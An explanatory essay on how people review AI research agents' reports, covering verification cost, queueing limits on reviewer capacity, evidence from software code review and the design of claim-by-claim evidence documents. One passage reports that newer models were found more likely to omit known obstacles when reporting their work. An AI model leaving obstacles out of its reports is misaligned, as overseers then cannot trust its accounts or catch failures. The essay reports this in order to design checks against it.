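# Human review of AI-generated research when output outruns checking

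## What is reviewed, and how people's input enters the process

An AI research agent is a program, built on a large language model, that takes a question and returns a finished report with citations, data analysis, body of code or proof. Unlike a chatbot, it picks the next step itself instead of leaving that to the user. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, makes the same distinction, defining an agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and selects its own actions within that stage. In human review, people check which statements in the result are right before anyone relies on it, and record what they find so that someone can fix the rest.

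### From a question to a report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the simplest form of agent, which can search the web, fetch a page, or stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and a fetch returns the text of a page. The agent repeats these two steps until it has a pool of evidence, from which the language model writes the report. Larger systems split the job among software components with different roles. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) describes Open Deep Research, an open-source agent from the company LangChain, in which a planner turns the question into a brief, a supervisor divides the brief into subtasks, several researchers search in parallel, and a reporter writes up the findings.

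Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, starts with a scientist's dataset and broad objective and works in cycles for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyse the data while others search the literature. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. They allow a human expert 15 minutes per paper, so the reading alone would take 375 hours. Each run produces three or four reports, in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it.

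### Why checking stays expensive

The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When he described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent, it returned five explanations within two days, and the top-ranked one was his team's unpublished answer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) emphasises how many years the agent could have saved. But Penadés could recognise the right answer immediately only because his team had already done the work. A laboratory starting fresh would have needed to test the five candidates before trusting any of them, and this would have taken a long time because cell lines grow no faster than they did before.

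A claim's verification cost is the time and skill a person needs to determine whether it is right. Length is a poor guide to this cost. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be quick to check.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements. PhD-level specialists checked reports that research agents had written on the specialists' own questions. A single hard claim could take hours, and a report can contain hundreds of claims, so the specialists checked a sample of about 40 from each. Checking 944 claims from 20 reports over four rounds still took more than 400 expert-hours, or roughly 25 minutes a claim. In a pilot, a specialist in one branch of language-model research was slower and less reliable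 when checking a report about a neighbouring branch.

Even after all that time, the specialists working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. About four in five of those claims contained a deliberate error, so the figure measures how well experts catch mistakes, and they would probably score differently on an ordinary report.

Some of the time that AI appears to save moves from writing to reading, and from the author to whoever finds the author's mistake (Lijo, 2026, *Counting the Bandages*). In a survey cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), 46% of scientists who reported saving time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. People who work with drug-development evidence gave a similar account in interviews for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026). They had encountered invented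 papers, wrong citations and inaccurate summaries, and one had stopped using AI to find literature.

### Where people put something in

A manual input channel is any place in an AI-run workflow where a person enters something that the process then uses. The term is not standard, but it is close to the "human-in-the-loop points" that Ding and colleagues record for the systems in their survey. Many systems have such channels. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) note in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* that AutoGen, a framework for linking several models, accepts human input, and that Agent Laboratory takes feedback at each stage of research. People use these channels for two different jobs, and a process that doesn't distinguish between them will go wrong in ways that are hard to trace.

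One of people's jobs is to supply what the agents lack. Briggs's *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* lists private data, fieldwork and taste in choosing questions among the things AI does not yet make cheap. Google DeepMind adds a laboratory's practical know-how, which scientists can now write down as "skills", short text files that tell an agent how to do a task. People supply most of this material before the agent starts, though they may also add an observation or a restricted document partway through. It changes what the agent can draw on, and so which claims the report can contain. A skill file also affects every later run that uses it.

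The other job is to judge what the agents made. This input enters once there is something to read, and its effect depends on its form:

- A verdict, the reviewer's recorded decision on a claim or a report (accept, correct, reject, unable to tell), changes whether anyone may rely on it.
- A correction changes the claim, and ought to change every other claim that rests on it.
- A rating, such as a score for the whole report, leaves the text alone. Its use is in deciding which agent or which instructions to run next time.

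Material from a person needs checking too. Celik and Al-Hashimi keep the origin of a claim separate from the evidence for it, since coming from a researcher does not make a suggestion reliable. A reviewer who rejects a claim and adds a better source complicates this, because the same entry then contains both a judgment and new material, and usually nobody has checked the new material.

### One report, there and back

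Suppose an organisation's agents deliver 60 reports a week, each with about 40 claims. Its three reviewers each have 15 hours a week for review. One report is for a city's transport department, which wants to know whether it can replace its diesel buses with battery buses by 2030 without enlarging the fleet. The department attaches its route schedules and a depot manager's notes from a winter trial, neither of which a web search would find.

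The agent searches, reads and writes a report. Software then breaks the report into claims, the smallest statements that a person can check separately and find right or wrong. The claims go into an evidence document, a shared document or table that lists each claim with its evidence and has fields for the reviewer to fill in. Huang and colleagues built one for their specialists, with the report on the left of the screen and boxes for a verdict and a short justification on the right. They used whole sentences rather than smaller claims, so one unsupported fact was enough to mark down the whole sentence. This avoids the work of splitting sentences but doesn't show which part was wrong.

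The reviewer reaches a claim that battery buses lose 30% of their range in winter, with a link to another operator's trial. Software can usually check that the trial report exists, but somebody has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim. Perhaps the operator measured the 30% only on the coldest days. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured both whether links worked and whether the sources supported the claims. For the leading commercial models in their test, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Support fell with more searching. As the limit on an agent's actions rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Another language model did the scoring, after people had reviewed a sample of its judgments,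 and newer models may well do better. Still, a working link is weak evidence that a claim is right. Even a source that does support the claim may be out of date or disagree with the rest of the literature.

Further down, the agent has combined the 30% with the route schedules and concluded that twelve routes need a midday charge, so the city needs more buses. That conclusion could be wrong even if every number is correct, for instance if the trial buses heated their cabins from the battery and the city's would not. Such reasoning errors seem to be more common than faulty sourcing. Independent scientists who judged 102 statements from Kosmos reports could reproduce 85.5% of those based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those from the literature, but found only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together to be accurate. The last figure is rough, because the percentages imply only 19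 statements of that type. A reviewer often has to rerun reasoning to check it, but may lack the materials to do so. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code but only 38% with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

The question itself may also have been the wrong one. If the depot's electricity connection can charge only a third of the fleet overnight, winter range hardly matters, and a reviewer who accepts all 40 claims will have missed the most useful thing to tell the department. Briggs treats importance as separate from correctness because importance depends on what the reader values. A column of sources won't show what matters here, and the depot manager may be the only person who knows.

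The reviewer records a verdict on each claim so that the next reader can tell checked claims from unread ones. This step is easily skipped under pressure. Sankaran and Banerjee watched twelve researchers in three teams try to produce a paper with AI tools in 100 minutes. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, and the log shows no decision for the other 27. The teams may have made some of those decisions privately, or the observers may have been too busy to note them. But two of the three teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting".

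Someone must then decide whether to send the report to the transport department. Celik and Al-Hashimi call this point a decision gate. Before work passes the gate, people examine the claims that the next step depends on, and an accountable person either has the open ones resolved or explicitly accepts them as open. The claims to examine here clearly include the winter-range figure and the twelve routes, but probably not a date in the background section.

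If the answer is no, the report goes back to the agent with the corrections, but the revision can damage other parts of the report. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave feedback to five research agents, which made over 90% of the requested changes. In the same revisions, the agents damaged 16% to 28% of the content that had been satisfactory, and their citations got worse. The agents were mostly 2025 systems, but in at least one of them, Open Deep Research, the problem comes from the design, which repeats the whole cycle of planning, searching and writing on every round and rewrites the report from scratch. The reviewer's earlier verdicts may then refer to sentences that no longer exist. It is safer to have the agent change only the claims in question, and to compare the new version with the old before carrying over any verdict.

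### Whether people should be the checkers

This was one of 60 reports, and the three reviewers have 45 hours for 2,400 claims, a little over a minute each. People disagree about how to handle such volumes. One camp holds that a person must approve whatever takes effect. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and guidelines for using AI commonly require a qualified person to check an output first, as *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes. Naito would sooner limit how much material enters review than hand the checking to AI, because an AI verifier needs verifying too. Celik and Al-Hashimi likewise let software keep the records but have human experts decide what counts as verified. On the other side, *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) calls mandatory human review of AI-written code a "dead end" and would reserve human review for flagged or high-risk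 changes. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) raises a problem for requiring human approval of everything. It argues that past a certain volume, reviewers still have the authority to approve work but can no longer understand it, and that the log shows the same approval whether or not they could.

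## Measuring the gap between output and review time

A team can work out whether its reviewers will keep up by collecting a few numbers over a week or two. The arrival rate is the number of reports that arrive each week. Review capacity is the number reviewers can properly check in a week, which is their total hours divided by the hours one report takes. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by review capacity. If it is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as reports keep arriving at that rate. If it is just below 1, the reviewers keep up on average, but reports wait far longer than most people would guess.

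The three reviewers who received the bus report have 45 hours a week between them. If a report takes two hours, they can review 22.5 reports a week. Two hours is optimistic, because it allows only three minutes for each of 40 claims. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study needed about 25 minutes a claim. At that pace, one report would take almost 17 hours, and the team would finish fewer than three a week. Reviewers can therefore finish a report in two hours only if they check most claims lightly and spend their time on a few.

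### How long a report waits

The most general result about queues is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

average number of open reports = arrival rate × average time each report spends in the system

"Time in the system" runs from a report's arrival to the reviewer's verdict. Little's law holds for any queue that is stable over the long run, even if reports arrive irregularly or are reviewed out of order, so a manager can estimate the average delay without tracking individual reports. If an average of 44 reports are open and 22 arrive each week, the average report takes two weeks.

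To predict the delay before it happens, one needs a model of the queue. The simplest gives

time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 22.5 reports a week, the results are:

| Reports arriving per week | Utilisation | Average time in system | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.13 weeks | 2 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.4 weeks | 8 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 2 weeks | 44 |
| 60 | 2.67 | no stable average | grows by 37.5 a week |

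Going from 20 reports to 22 adds 10% to the work and makes the delay five times as long. A queue forms even when reviewers can handle more reports than usually arrive, because they can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. If they can check only half a report more per week than usually arrives, the backlog from one bad week can take months to clear.

The formula assumes that reports arrive randomly and independently, that review times vary a lot (many short reviews and a few very long ones), that the reviewers work through one shared queue as if they were a single fast reviewer, and that the rates stay the same for a long time. Modelling the three reviewers separately barely changes the delays, which become 0.45 and 2.05 weeks. If every review took exactly two hours, the wait before review would halve, and the delay at 22 reports a week would be about one week. If agents all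 deliver their work overnight, delays are longer than the formula predicts because the reports arrive in bursts.

The two-week figure is a long-run average that assumes constant rates. If a team starts with an empty queue and receives 22 reports a week, its typical backlog would take more than half a year to reach even half of 44. The team could therefore run at 98% utilisation for months without noticing a problem.

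At 60 reports a week, the problem is obvious immediately if the reviewers keep spending two hours on each report. After four weeks they have 150 unread reports, which would take nearly seven weeks to clear if nothing new came in. Reviewing all 60 at that pace takes 120 hours a week, which would fully occupy eight reviewers, so nine is more realistic. If the reviewers instead spend 45 minutes on each report, the queue looks healthy, with short waits and few open reports, and only a record of the time spent on each one would show the change.

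### Rework and interruptions

Some reports go back to the agent for correction and then need another review. If a share *r* of all reviews ends this way, and a second review takes as long as the first, the formula becomes

time in system = 1 / (capacity × (1 − *r*) − arrivals)

where the time now covers all of a report's reviews, though not the agent's own work in between. With 20 new reports a week and one review in ten leading to a return, the delay rises from 0.4 weeks to four. Once *r* passes 11%, the backlog grows without limit. Reviewers save most of this if they reread only what changed: at half an hour per second look, the returns cost about one hour a week instead of more than four. But this is safe only if software confirms that the rest of the report is as they left it.

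Interruptions reduce capacity. If each of the three reviewers loses 20 minutes a day, the team loses five hours a week and can review only 20 reports, so it has no slack if 20 arrive. The lost time includes finding one's place again, so a few questions from colleagues can use up the 20 minutes. Agents also interrupt people. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026), Boonstra, a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes a constant stream of tiny requests to approve a changed line or an adjusted tool call. Her team introduced quiet hours to keep these requests out of evenings and weekends.

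Boonstra also describes a delay that the formula leaves out because it treats every item as independent. Her team had split a huge code change into pieces for review. The first piece couldn't go in without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week nobody could test the whole change. The team now lets reviewers approve a piece on condition that its tests pass, which avoids waits of up to 12 hours. Research reports can depend on each other in the same way. If four of them use the same winter-range figure, all four wait for whoever is checking it.

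### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens when output outgrows review comes from software, where every change and approval leaves a timestamp. Developers propose a change in a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

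The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

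AI caused only part of the increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer before and after first using the tools, relative to coworkers whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, and they are more certain of its direction than its size. The raw count is still the right one for a queue calculation, because reviewers have to deal with everything that arrives, whatever caused it.

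Because the company also had more developers, its total volume of pull requests rose 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
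| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the volume of changes also tripled, the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The company-wide figures are consistent with this. After the surge, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and about 21% of them received review comments. That is about two-thirds more commented reviews than before, from 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each person therefore seems to have had a nearly fixed capacity for reviews that produce a comment, and the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person.

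Waiting times followed the same course. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Across the company, the time within which 90% of changes were finished rose to nearly 66 hours during 2025, then fell because fewer changes went through careful review. For changes that received a written comment, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. These figures are elapsed times, and the time people spent reading is unknown.

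None of this showed up in the company's count of reverts, the changes that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and a developer's own share didn't rise after starting to use AI. Reverts per developer went up 1.4 times, but pull requests went up 1.8 times in the same estimates. Authors also weren't disproportionately busy fixing what they had just merged. Within a week of an AI-written change, the same author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to merge a bug fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to merge a new feature, and the difference between the two increases is well within chance.

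The doubling comes from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so it is probably near the upper end of what others should expect. In repositories from before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant. Reviewers elsewhere could therefore face less pressure, or more if their company can't increase the number of reviewers by half.

### How gains shrink before release

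A merged change still isn't a product in anyone's hands. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of AI's effect survives to that point. They combined public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub with usage records for more than 100,000 developers, and matched each adopter of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Among developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the increases were:

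| Stage | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the newest tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that agents that work alone can't release software themselves, so the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose 140%, which is still much more than the rise in releases.

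Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human work at the later stages, which AI output needs and can't easily replace. They express this as an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well one input can stand in for another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate is 0.25. If AI output *A* and human effort *H* matter equally at some stage (a simplification, just to get a feel for the number), an elasticity of 0.25 means

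output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting from *A* = *H* = 1, doubling the AI output raises the result by 21%, and even infinite AI output raises it by only 26%. Doubling both AI output and human effort doubles the result. An organisation in this position gains very little from more agents until it has more review.

Review is only part of that human effort, however. The steepest fall in the table, from lines of code to commits, comes before a colleague sees anything and may largely reflect more verbose code. Between pull request and release, people also test, polish and decide what is worth releasing. Demand may also be limited, which faster review wouldn't change. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

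### How much AI work still needs people

Anthropic has reported similar limits from its own use of AI. Its model Claude writes most of the company's code, and human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code and wants the world to have an AI pause button*. In August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026).

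OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. It varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the increase since March may come from researchers handing over different tasks.

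Every task still needs review by a person or a machine check (a test that software runs without human judgment), because nobody knows in advance which tasks belong to the 46%. A higher success rate mainly reduces rework, which saves a lot of time when the review queue is near its limit but can't compensate for unlimited growth in volume. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). A researcher could check all of that in one working day only if checking took less than about 18% as long as doing the work, and would then have no time for anything else. Some of the researchers told OpenAI that agents still produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

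In the natural sciences, the later stage is often an experiment. For *AI in Science*, a study led by Google and Google DeepMind, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). The scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. These findings are all self-reported, and a longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily bad if the best ones get tested first. But a growing backlog is what one would expect when scientists use the saved hours to produce more hypotheses and the laboratory stays the same size. Google DeepMind considers validation the most urgent question that AI-generated ideas raise for policymakers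 and science funders.

It is harder to say how much of the checking actually happens. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater expertise. They may have checked the answers to the other two-thirds on paper or in the laboratory, or not at all. In an accompanying survey of 251 scientists, about 45% said that having to check or correct answers limited the tool's usefulness, according to UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*.

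### When approval becomes a formality

Romanchuk and Bondar offer a theory of what happens to approval under this kind of load. They write *G* for the rate at which decisions need approval and *H* for the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them, so *G*/*H* is utilisation. They define verifying a decision as being able to reconstruct its inputs, how they were processed and how the decision could fail, within the time available. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where a decision takes effect and nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to verify it.

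If a team receives 60 reports a week, can properly check 22.5 and approves all 60, at least 37.5 approvals a week lack a proper check. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that each item needs its own human sign-off, that nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole and that the organisation rewards speed. Under those assumptions, better tools or training only move the point at which the problem begins.

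Romanchuk and Bondar make two further claims that don't follow from arithmetic. The first is that review collapses suddenly past some multiple of *H*, which they don't estimate. Reviewers then have too little time per decision to understand anything, so they switch to signals such as a pass from the automated tests. The second is that adding more automated tests makes this worse, because each new test result takes less effort to read than the work. They illustrate these claims with invented examples and give no measurements.

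Data from He and colleagues bear on both claims. Commented reviews per person held steady while the load doubled, so review didn't collapse at that company. Reviewers seem to have kept examining about as many changes as before and approved the rest with little scrutiny, which is better than skimming everything if they pick the right changes to examine. The load may never have reached the critical multiple, but the claim is hard to test without an estimate of that multiple. AI review also spread as careful human review receded. Either change could have caused the other, though, since a company with overloaded reviewers has good reason to buy automated review.

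Approval without a comment also doesn't always mean that the reviewer skipped the check. Reviewers already approved half of the company's pull requests this way before the surge, and an experienced reviewer can read a change, agree with it and have nothing to add.

The flat revert rate is the most natural objection to worrying about any of this. If reviewers understood less of what they approved, more bad changes should have got through, and someone should have had to undo them. The data do count against a sudden fall in quality. They don't refute Romanchuk and Bondar, whose argument concerns who can answer for a decision, and a decision can turn out well without anyone having understood it. Reverts also miss much of the harm that weaker review could do:

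- Someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and colleagues who read less code notice less. A security hole or a slightly wrong calculation can sit there for years.
- Once other work depends on a faulty change, it's easier to repair the fault than to undo the change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than new features at 2.1 times. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones.
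- Code that works but that nobody understands is expensive to change later. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, which is too soon for most of that cost to appear.

He et al. acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability, and claim only to have found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts stayed flat, but I expect that to offer little reassurance about research reports.

 

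Errors in software are easier to notice and undo than errors in a report. Faulty code can fail a test, crash or draw complaints within days, and one click often undoes it. If the transport department buys extra buses because a report gave the wrong winter range, there is no similar warning, and the buses may run for fifteen years before anyone asks whether the city needed them.

Romanchuk and Bondar propose making someone answerable for a whole batch or system instead of each item, so that the responsibility is one a person can actually exercise. He et al. suggest setting targets for how much people review and how deeply, alongside output targets, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. Either policy requires recording the hours reviewers spend as well as their verdicts.

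## Designing the evidence document

In *What rebuilding a systematic review taught me about using AI responsibly*, Du describes finding an old conference abstract while his team was rebuilding a medical review. It contained exact study counts and pooled effects, so a difficult part of the work seemed done. He looked for the extraction sheet, analysis code and references behind the numbers, but found no trail he could follow. Because nobody could tell whether the figures were right, the team marked them as unverified and started again.

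Without a record of where a number came from, checking it takes about as much work as producing it. An evidence document reduces that work by giving reviewers what they would otherwise have to look for. It works if a competent person can read a row, open the source and reach a verdict much faster than they could answer the question from scratch, while still noticing when the claim is wrong. The second condition is harder to meet, since hiding a problem can also make a row quick to check.

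### The claim and its support

The *claim* field holds one statement, including the conditions under which it is supposed to be true. Before Du extracts a number, he writes a sentence stating which patients it describes, what the comparison was, and which outcome it measures and when. This keeps numbers that measure different things from ending up under one spreadsheet heading. Similarly, a claim that buses have 30% less range in winter needs to include the baseline, the type of bus, and the temperature.

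In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the research paper with a package of linked files that AI agents can read and run. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) lists the fields for each claim in such a package. One field gives the result that would disprove the claim, so a reviewer has something specific to look for. Another lists the other claims it depends on. If the winter range is corrected, this record shows that the claim that twelve routes need a midday charge may also need correcting.

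The type of a claim determines what evidence it needs. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) defines four types for AI-written research papers. A citation claim needs a source that exists and supports it, a numerical claim needs a recorded output such as a log, and a claim about method needs matching code. A conclusion needs supporting claims and reasoning that connects them. Labelling the type stops an agent from citing a link as support for an inference. The claim about the twelve routes is a conclusion, so no trial report can establish it alone.

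The *source* field should identify the exact version of a document and the data behind it. In a cancer project, Du's team found that a paper that seemed to confirm an earlier result had reused a public dataset. Counting both would have made the finding look better replicated than it was, so Du now keeps a ledger that links papers to patient groups and datasets. A search on electric buses could easily return a trial report, a press release and a trade article that all describe the same 20 vehicles.

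The *passage and location* prevent the most common problem with citations, which is a real source that doesn't support the claim. *EviStreams* (2026) presents a tool that fills in tables from medical studies and gives the verbatim quote behind each value. Software can catch invented quotes by searching the source for them, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the quote supports the claim. The quote should include the sentences around the number, because authors tend to put the conditions there.

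The *calculation or code* field holds the inputs, the formula or script, and the settings, so that others can reproduce the number. Published papers are a poor model for how much detail to include. Liu and colleagues checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them.

### What the report leaves out

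A careful reviewer is much less likely to notice a missing number than a wrong one. Three fields are meant to show what is missing.

The *Evidence against* field guards against selective evidence. For each major finding, Du records what the evidence shows, the strongest claim it supports and a claim it does not support. An agent required to fill in *Evidence against* may just write "none", which is of little use unless the agent also lists the searches that found nothing.

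The part on *what was tried and failed* includes negative results that would otherwise be left out. Suppose an agent runs ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there. The chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the report contains only that analysis, the reviewer has no reason to doubt it. Failures also make up most of what agents do. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on a set of research-engineering tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. For each dead end, their format records the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson.

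*What was not done* keeps readers from taking an omission to mean that nothing is wrong. In a recent review, Du's team had 9,643 search records, or 5,032 after consolidating exact duplicates. The team didn't begin screening because it still had another database to deal with and no one had independently reviewed its search strategy, even though the spreadsheet already looked substantial. Du would rather see "not yet searched" in a cell than find it empty.

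Newer models may not report this information unprompted. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted from the system card in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

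The agent should therefore have to complete this field and be asked explicitly about obstacles, but reviewers shouldn't depend on its answer. The agent's log also records failed downloads, error messages and refused logins, and software can copy these records directly into the document.

### The reviewer's entries

The reviewer fills in the remaining fields. The *verdict* needs an "unable to tell" option so that a reviewer who lacks the time or expertise doesn't have to guess. The *reason* can be a single sentence, but the agent needs it to identify what to fix, and a second reviewer needs it to have something specific to disagree with.

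The *action taken* records what changed in the report and which dependent claims the reviewer reopened. It prevents a common failure, in which nobody acts on a correct objection. *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions* shows the value of keeping such a record. The team had Microsoft's Copilot extract data from 76 publications, checked the output in two rounds and recorded every modification. They made minor amendments for 43 of the 76, mostly to make descriptions consistent or to calculate figures missing from the publications. Readers can therefore see how much the team changed the AI's draft and in what ways.

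*Time spent* provides the figure for review capacity and shows when reviewers have started to rush.

### One claim, filled in twice

Below is the row for the winter range of battery buses, first done well and then done badly. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Done well | Done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Battery buses lose 30% of their range in winter | Battery buses lose 30% of their range in winter |
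| Type | Numerical, from a source | Fact |
| Source | Operator's trial report, final version, 20 buses, one winter | Link to the operator's website |
| Passage and location | Page 14: "On days below −10 °C, mean range was 168 km, against 240 km in the reference period." | "Cold weather had a substantial effect on range." |
| Calculation | 1 − 168/240 = 30% | 30%, see source |
| Evidence against | Page 17 of the same report: mean range over the whole winter was 197 km, a loss of 18% | No major conflicting evidence |
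| Tried and failed | Looked for a second trial; found two, neither with temperatures | (empty) |
| Not done | Could not open the annex on cabin heating; the city's heating system is unknown | Further research may be useful |
| Verdict | Correct | Accept |
| Reason | The 30% applies only to the coldest days | Source checked |
| Action taken | Reworded the claim; reopened the claim about twelve routes; asked the depot about heating | None |
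| Time spent | 9 minutes | (empty) |

Both versions make the same claim based on the same trial. The quotation in the bad version is real, and a software search would find it in the report, but it doesn't contain the 30% figure. The reviewer who wrote "source checked" may honestly have clicked the link, seen a trial of electric buses in winter and moved on.

The agent in the bad version also passed over the 18% three pages later, which changes the advice. A bus with a 180 km daily route can't complete it on a day when its range is 168 km, but can when its range is 197 km. If the city has only a week or two below −10 °C each year, the department might manage by keeping a few old diesel buses, which would be far cheaper than enlarging the fleet. The good version still contains a claim that is wrong as written, but the reviewer could see this in nine minutes.

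Entries such as "No major conflicting evidence" and "further research may be useful" are worse than empty cells, because they make it look as if somebody considered the question but give the reviewer nothing to check.

### What medicine has learned from checking AI-filled tables

Medicine has the most developed practice with such documents. In a systematic review, researchers gather the studies on a question and copy each one's findings into a table, a step called data extraction. Increasingly, an AI fills in the table and a person checks it.

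*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest comparison of human and AI-assisted extraction. During six ongoing reviews, people extracted data from 63 studies without AI, and Claude models extracted data from the same studies with a person verifying the results. Adjudicators then judged 9,341 items without knowing which method had produced each one.

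| | AI with human check | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Items with an error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the needed data captured | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of entered data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently. The models were Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all long outdated, so their error rates are probably a poor guide to those of current models. Nearly everything in the finished tables was right, and the main fault was missing data, even though a person had already checked the AI's tables. A reviewer who checks only the filled cells will therefore confirm almost all of them and miss most of the errors. People extracting data by hand also tended to leave data out.

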